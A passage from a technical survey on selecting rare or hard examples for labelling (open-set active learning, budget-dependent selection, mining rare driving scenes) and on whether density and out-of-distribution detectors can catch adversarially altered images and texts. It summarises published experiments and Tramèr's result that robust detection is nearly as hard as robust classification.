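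Besides rare examples and hard ones, there are examples that a particular model can't learn. A question about the first word on a car is neither ambiguous nor necessarily rare, but a model that can't read will get it wrong however many examples it sees. People can easily answer these questions, so these questions belong in a test set of natural adversarial examples, but labelling them to retrain that model would be a waste. A model that can read text might learn from them. The filter for distance and laser points wouldn't remove them, because nothing is wrong with the sensor data. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest training a second model between rounds to separate learnable examples from unlearnable ones.

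### Pools with unknown classes

Objects of unknown classes also waste labels, because they can't serve as training examples for any class the model has. They are common in pools collected from the web. *Meta-Query-Net* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2022) cites an average precision of 82% for image search engines, and 48% for less popular subjects. The paper calls the share of selected examples that belong to known classes *purity*, and the amount the model learns from them *informativeness*. The two conflict because pictures of unknown classes tend to look both uncertain and diverse.

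Their experiments treated some classes of a dataset as known and added pictures from the others, so that unknown classes made up 10% to 60% of the pool. Labelling took ten rounds, and marking a picture as unknown used as much of the labelling budget as labelling it. The table gives the final accuracy on the 40 known classes of CIFAR-100 and the 50 known classes of ImageNet. CCAL and SIMILAR are earlier methods that favour purity.

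| Selection | CIFAR-100, 10% unknown | CIFAR-100, 60% unknown | ImageNet, 10% unknown | ImageNet, 60% unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 60.9% | 47.4% | 62.7% | 48.2% |
| Lowest confidence | 62.8% | 45.4% | 63.6% | 45.0% |
| Core-Set | 63.8% | 48.3% | 63.6% | 49.0% |
| CCAL | 61.2% | 50.2% | 61.7% | 51.2% |
| SIMILAR | 60.1% | 50.6% | 63.9% | 52.8% |
| MQ-Net | 66.4% | 52.8% | 65.4% | 54.1% |

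Selecting the least confident predictions beat random selection when 10% of the pool came from unknown classes, but did worse than random at 60%. Filtering for purity clearly helped in the heavily mixed pools but helped little or not at all in the cleaner ones, presumably because the filter also rejected unusual pictures of known classes.

MQ-Net, Park and colleagues' method, learns how to balance purity and informativeness from the labels already collected. Each picture has a purity score from an OOD detector and an informativeness score, such as a prediction of the classifier's loss. A small network combines the two into one ranking. After each round, it trains on the newly labelled pictures to rank those with a high loss first, with the loss of every unknown picture set to zero. The network's weights can't be negative, so a picture that is better on both scores always ranks higher. Without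 this constraint, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10% unknown pictures fell from 93.1% to about 87%.

The learned balance shifted towards informativeness over the rounds and towards purity as the share of unknown classes grew. Early on, almost any picture of a known class helps a classifier, but later the unusual ones help it enough to justify wasting some labels. The 20.14% improvement in the abstract is relative to the worst method in one column, and the gain over the second best method in that column was 2.4%.

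How quickly people can reject a picture also matters. With 40% unknown pictures in the CIFAR-10 pool, selecting by lowest confidence reached 91.1% when a rejection used half as much of the labelling budget as a label, but 80.1% when it used four times as much. MQ-Net fell from 92.5% to 87.4%. If labellers have a quick "none of these" button, a search can still work when its ranking includes a fair number of unknown pictures.

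### How many labels the budget buys

The right choice of examples also depends on how many labels the model will have in total. *Active Learning on a Budget*, by Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), recommends typical examples when labels are few and atypical ones when there are many. They explain the switch with a model that has two separate regions of data, one of which needs fewer examples to learn. Suppose the easy region holds 80% of all inputs and the other region takes ten times as many examples to learn equally well. If m labels, in some suitable unit, are spread at random, and error falls exponentially, the total error is

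0.8 · exp(−0.8m) + 0.2 · exp(−0.1 · 0.2m)

An extra label in the easy region lowers the error at a rate of 0.8 · exp(−0.8m), and one in the difficult region at a rate of 0.02 · exp(−0.02m). At m = 1, these rates are 0.36 and 0.02, so the easy region is the better choice. At m = 10, they are 0.0003 and 0.016, so the difficult region is better, because the easy region has almost no error left to remove. The two rates are equal at m = ln(40) / 0.78, or about 4.7. Hacohen and colleagues prove that the better choice changes in this way for a broad family of error curves.

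For small budgets, they propose a method called TypiClust. It measures how typical an example is by the inverse of its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours, which is a density score turned upside down:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled pool without labels, and use its feature vectors.
2. Divide the pool into as many clusters as there will be labelled examples.
3. From each of the largest clusters without a label, take the most typical example.

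With one to ten labels per class in each round, TypiClust clearly beat random selection on several image datasets, while the usual active learning methods were no better than random. Choosing the *least* typical example in each cluster did badly. So did choosing typical examples without clustering, because it selected nearly identical pictures.

Uncertainty fails at small budgets because of the examples it selects, not only because a barely trained network estimates it poorly. Hacohen and colleagues trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its margins to pick examples for a new network. Picking the examples the first network was least certain about made the new network worse than the usual uncertainty methods did.

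Choosing rare examples gives only a modest advantage at large labeling budgets. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) reversed TypiClust to pick the most atypical examples. With many labels, this beat random selection but wasn't competitive with the best methods.

Waymo's experiment began with plenty of labels. If tracks are spread evenly over the recordings and 1,268 tracks are 3% of the pool, the pool held about 42,000 tracks and the labelled tenth held about 4,700. At the random rate of 2.6%, only about 120 of those 4,700 would be large vehicles, so filtered density mining added more than three times as many large vehicles as the detector had started with. A team with only 50 labelled tracks would probably do better to label ordinary cars first. This may also explain why density-based strategies for text prefer typical examples, the opposite of Waymo's ranking.

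### Driving data in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on mining rare scenes from driving data replaces or supplements density with descriptions in words. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (Tsujimoto, 2025) still uses outlier scores on features. It finds unusual objects with an isolation forest and with t-SNE, which projects feature vectors onto a map with few dimensions. It then keeps the meaningful ones by filtering on concepts from a vision-language model, a network that relates pictures to text. On the nuScenes driving dataset, the selected data improved 3D detection more than the same amount of random data, especially for trailers and bicycles. That comparison alone can't separate the contribution of the outlier scores from that of the concepts.

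For a newer dataset, Waymo used another approach, searching logs covering millions of miles with hand-written rules and multimodal language models (*WOD-E2E*, 2025). The rules use automatic labels for objects, maps and movements to find scenes in set categories, including construction zones, special vehicles, and animals or furniture on the road. Rules are easy to check, but they can find only the kinds of rare scenes that someone has thought of.

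Rarity can also come from counting. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes each driving scene as a list of elements and gives element e the score

r(e) = log((N + α) / (n_e + α))

where N is the number of images, n_e is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant. With 100,000 images and α = 1, a crossing that appears in half of them scores 0.7, and an overturned lorry that appears in ten scores 9.1. An image's rarity is the sum over its elements, corrected so that crowded scenes don't score highly just for containing many common things. Anyone can see why an image ranks high, which a flow's density doesn't reveal. But a sum over elements misses rare combinations of common ones, like the white dogs in Lakkaraju and colleagues' experiment.

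*nuReasoning* (2026) rates scenes by how strongly the car must react. An automatic evaluator scored more than 100,000 30-second clips, giving low scores to normal driving and high scores to scenes that call for strong braking or an evasive lane change. Experts confirmed 81.72% of the candidates that passed this screening as significant events. That precision is high, but it doesn't measure how many such events the screening missed, and engineers had already filtered the logs. The score also doesn't measure rarity, since a strangely shaped trailer parked at the roadside might require no reaction.

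*SearchAD* (2026) is a benchmark for such searches. It combines more than 423,000 frames from 11 driving datasets, with hand-drawn boxes around objects in 90 rare categories, some of which appear fewer than 50 times. It tests how well a system retrieves these objects from a text description or an example picture. This kind of search suits a team that already knows what its model gets wrong, while a density score is more useful for finding kinds of object that nobody has named yet.

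Some researchers generate the missing examples once they know what is missing. *OpenLongTail* (2026) compares driving models trained on random, real long-tail and synthetic long-tail data. *M4World* (2026) adapts a driving simulator to a truck hauling trees, using only a few real clips, and trains a detector on the simulated ones. The detector then found more of these trucks, while its accuracy on ordinary scenes stayed about the same. Generation reduces the number of rare examples that a search must find, but someone still has to find the first few clips.

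## Inputs altered to cause errors

Researchers had earlier used density estimates in feature space to detect perturbed adversarial examples. If these altered inputs reliably fell in sparse regions, it would be more plausible that natural errors do too. The first experiments suggested that altered inputs are outliers, but those experiments often used large changes. Smaller changes can cause errors without making an input look unusual to a detector.

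### Comparing batches

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that altered inputs can't follow the distribution a model has learned, because the model would then classify them correctly. They tested this with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares two batches of inputs, a₁ to a_n and b₁ to b_m:

MMD = max_f [(1/n) Σ_i f(a_i) − (1/m) Σ_j f(b_j)]

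The discrepancy is the largest gap between the two batches' average values of f, where f can be any function in a family of smooth functions. The researchers resampled the data 10,000 times to find out how large a gap chance alone would produce. They counted a batch size as sufficient only if the test detected the altered inputs in all 200 repetitions.

The data were handwritten digits (MNIST), Android apps and medical measurements. For most combinations of dataset and alteration method, 50 altered inputs were enough. Some combinations needed only 10, and one on MNIST needed 100. Even 500 were not enough for digits altered to fool a decision tree, where the alteration changed one pixel on average.

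A batch can differ from the training data without containing any outliers. For example, the test would flag a batch of 50 ordinary sevens, because the training set contains other digits too. The test also compares raw inputs instead of feature vectors, and harmless changes affect its result. On MNIST, the discrepancy was 0.11 between ordinary training and test digits, 0.60 for one set of altered digits, and 1.02 for digits that were only blurred.

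The test can't identify which inputs in a batch are altered, so Grosse and colleagues also trained networks with an extra class for altered inputs. On MNIST, these networks put nearly all the digits altered by one method in this class, along with 84% of those altered by another. But such a network learns to recognize particular alterations rather than to measure how rare an input is.

### Combining density with uncertainty

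In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) scored images individually in feature space. They fitted a kernel density estimate to the last-layer features of each class, then measured a new image's density under the estimate for the class the network predicted. If the network classifies an altered 3 as an 8, this density is low unless the image's features lie among those of real 8s.

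Density can miss an altered image whose features end up close to the wrong class. The researchers therefore added an uncertainty score from Monte Carlo dropout, based on how much the network's outputs varied over 50 runs. They expected this score to be high near a decision boundary, even where the density looks normal.

The table compares altered CIFAR-10 images with their originals. One set of alterations stopped as soon as the predicted label changed, and the other continued well past that point.

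| Alteration | More uncertain than the original | Less dense than the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped when the label changed | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| Continued well past that point | 4.0% | 98.8% |

In the second row, the network's uncertainty is usually lower for the altered image than for the original, so only density can be used to detect the alteration. This resembles a confident mistake on a natural image, but the comparison uses each image's original, and a search for natural errors has no originals to compare against.

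A detector that combined the two scores did better than either score alone. Its AUROC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on house numbers. The negatives included images with random noise of about the same size as the alterations, so the detector wasn't simply responding to noise. However, it had learned how to weight the two scores by training on images altered by the same methods as the test images.

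### Foreign images and altered images

Lee and colleagues tested their Mahalanobis score on foreign and altered images. Their full method combines scores from several layers. Before scoring an image, it shifts the image very slightly in the direction that makes it look more ordinary, which they found separates ordinary images from foreign ones better. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the shift raised the share of house-number images detected as foreign from 91.5% to 96.4%. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, the full method detected between 90.9% and 91.9% of the images in three foreign datasets, while the top softmax probability detected about 20%.

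For those results, the researchers tuned the detector on a sample from each foreign dataset. When they tuned it on altered images instead, it detected only 42% to 70% of the foreign images for CIFAR-100. Evidently, the features that distinguish altered images don't always distinguish foreign ones.

The next table gives the AUROC for detecting altered CIFAR-10 images. BIM, DeepFool and CW are published methods for altering images. The researchers tuned the detector on images altered either by the method in that row ("same") or by a simpler method ("other"). The rival detector combines kernel density with the top softmax probability.

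| Method of alteration | Rival, same | Rival, other | Mahalanobis, same | Mahalanobis, other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIM | 82.3% | 16.2% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 81.1% | 76.8% | 91.6% | 78.1% |
| CW | 55.9% | 56.3% | 95.8% | 93.9% |

The Mahalanobis score did better throughout, and it usually worked well on unfamiliar alterations too. The other method's 16.2% means that it rated the altered image as more ordinary in about 84% of pairs. Feinman and colleagues' results suggest a reason. Some alterations make a network less confident and others make it more confident, so a detector trained to treat low confidence as a sign of alteration can rate the second kind as more ordinary than unaltered images.

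Even the high figures don't show whether altered images are outliers in the last layer's features, because the method uses altered images to set each layer's weight. Lee and colleagues also found that earlier layers often detected DeepFool images better than the last layer did.

### Altered text

The clearest evidence that altered inputs can be outliers in the last layer comes from text. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, studied texts in which an algorithm had replaced words so that a classifier changed its answer while the meaning was supposed to stay the same. They needed no altered texts to fit or tune their detector. It works on feature vectors of 768 numbers from BERT or RoBERTa, language models trained further as classifiers:

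1. Reduce each vector to 100 numbers with *kernel principal component analysis*, a version of the method that can also follow curved patterns in the data.
2. For each class, find a subset of the training vectors whose covariance matrix has a small determinant, so that stray points don't distort the fit.
3. Fit a Gaussian to that subset, and flag texts with a low density.

Reducing the vectors to their main directions helped here, but it made detection worse in several of the image experiments. Some variances in the covariance matrices of the full vectors were as small as 10⁻¹². Inverting such a matrix magnifies tiny differences enormously, so many of the discarded directions probably contributed mostly noise.

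The detector had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, alteration method and model. On long film reviews from IMDB, it scored between 95.2% and 99.0%, compared with 92.4% to 95.3% for ordinary class Gaussians and 67.0% to 78.4% for GPT-2 perplexity. On SST-2, whose film reviews are about a tenth as long, it scored between 80.6% and 90.4%.

These results may not carry over to images, because a text can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. Replacing a word often means using a rarer one, and one of the rival detectors looks for rare words. An altered review may therefore be unusual in the ordinary sense.

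### Changes of one part in 255

Chen, Li and colleagues, who developed ATOM, tested much smaller changes to images in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020). They altered test images to fool a classifier, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range. They then measured how many of these images various detectors flagged as out-of-distribution, at a threshold that also flags 5% of ordinary images.

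| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 10.75% | 0.06% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 7.13% | 4.29% |
| Outlier exposure | 12.22% | 4.36% |

Across both datasets, the nine detectors flagged between 0.06% and 12.95% of the altered images. Flagging images at random would catch 5%, so all three detectors in the table did worse than chance on CIFAR-100. MSP flagged almost no images, presumably because the alterations made the classifier more confident in its wrong answers than it usually is in right ones.

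The size of the changes explains part of the difference from the earlier results. On CIFAR-10, the average change in Feinman and colleagues' experiments was between 0.48 and 3.45, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 1/255 gives a distance of only 0.22. The tuning also differed, because Chen and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis detector to recognise foreign images, not altered ones.

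Chen and colleagues think a detector should accept a slightly altered image of a dog because the image still belongs to the training distribution, so they don't regard the low numbers as a failure of the detectors. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, likewise place altered inputs closer to the training data than images with a changed style or setting. On this view, the way to handle altered images is to improve the classifier.

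The results suggest that errors can also occur where data are plentiful. An image that the model misclassifies can differ only slightly from one it classifies correctly, so a score that measures similarity to the training data provides little basis for telling them apart.

### Robust detection

An adversary can target the detector instead of the classifier. Karunanayake and colleagues call resistance to such attacks *robust OOD detection*. They use *unified robustness* for a single method that handles both foreign inputs and inputs altered to fool the classifier.

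In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues again changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, this time to make ordinary images look foreign to the detector and foreign images look ordinary. The table shows the share of foreign images that passed as ordinary, averaged over six foreign datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the training data.

| Detector | Unaltered images | Altered images |
| --- | --- | --- |
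| MSP | 51.7% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31.0% | 89.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 4.5% | 100.0% |
| ALOE | 5.5% | 54.0% |

Outlier exposure was the best of these detectors on unaltered images, but it gave no protection on altered ones. Chen and colleagues' own method, ALOE, extends outlier exposure by altering both the ordinary training images and the outliers.

ALOE's benefit depends heavily on the task. For a traffic-sign classifier, only 0.7% of the altered foreign images passed with ALOE, compared with 97.6% with MSP. For CIFAR-100, 92.0% still passed with ALOE. ALOE also did worse there on unaltered images, with an AUROC of 83.7%, compared with 87.7% for ordinary outlier exposure.

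Newer detectors that work with an already trained classifier have mostly not addressed the problem. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 of them on images altered to fool the classifier, and rated only the Mahalanobis distance and its relative version as even partly robust. The other 14 include the k-th neighbour distance, ViM and SCALE, which all do well on at least some natural images. Lorenz and colleagues recommend testing every new detector on a standard set of altered images, so that users know its limits.

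### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Many detectors of altered inputs lost most of their effectiveness when researchers tested them against an adversary who knew about them. Yoo and colleagues' text detector lost less than most, dropping 3 to 6 points of AUROC against an adversary with partial knowledge. They acknowledge that an adversary with full access to the model could evade the detector, although the resulting texts contained errors that people would notice.

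Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to expect such failures. He proves that a detector that withstands every change up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2. This suggests that noticing that an image has been tampered with is not much easier than working out what it originally showed.

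Suppose a detector labels a photograph "dog" and is robust up to a distance of 8 around it, meaning that for every image within that distance, the detector either answers "dog" or rejects the image. Someone then alters the photograph by a distance of 4, and the detector rejects the result. We can recover the label by searching all images within 4 of the altered one for any that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original photograph is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so the detector must label it "dog".

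In symbols, with x for the original, x̂ for the altered image and x′ for the image that the search finds,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

For the same reason, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε.

The proof doesn't provide a practical classifier, because it requires searching every image near a given one, which is infeasible with a deep network. In principle, good detectors could exist even if good practical classifiers don't. Tramèr doubts that this makes detection much easier than classification, because the construction needs no extra training data and the evidence he cites suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power.

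He uses the result to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have a classification error of 5%, a miss rate of up to 19% and a false alarm rate of up to 20%, so it should handle at least 56% of images under attack correctly. By the theorem, there should then be a classifier with 56% accuracy against attacks at half the distance. The best one he knew of had 10%. For Lee and colleagues' detector, the implied accuracy is 81% and the best known was 59%. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

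That doesn't prove the 12 claims false, but weak testing is the more likely explanation. Most of the researchers had tried a fixed set of alterations and treated the results as if they covered every possible alteration.

### Ranking a pool without an adversary

Tramèr's argument concerns the worst image within some distance of an original, but a natural adversarial example has no original, and nobody has optimised it against the detector. Karunanayake and colleagues give the example of a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a car's vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky.

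Errors that an adversary can find easily may hardly ever occur by chance. On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues' alterations cut accuracy from 82.6% to 7% or less, while random noise of about the same size cut it only to 79.2%. On house numbers, the noise cut accuracy from 92.2% to 79.2%, still far less than the alterations did. An ordinary pool of photographs should therefore contain few errors of the kind that defeated the detectors in Chen and colleagues' tests.

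A score can also be useful for a search even when it is much too weak for a defence. Labelling the sparsest 1% of a pool can be worthwhile even if it finds only 5% of the errors. A detector that rejected the same 1% would be nearly useless as a defence, because an adversary could use any of the errors it accepted.

An attacker could avoid altering anything by picking a photograph that the classifier gets wrong and the detector scores as ordinary. Selecting from a large enough collection is a way of optimising against the detector. A density score that ranks a natural pool well therefore gives no security guarantee, even against an attacker who uses only unmodified photographs.
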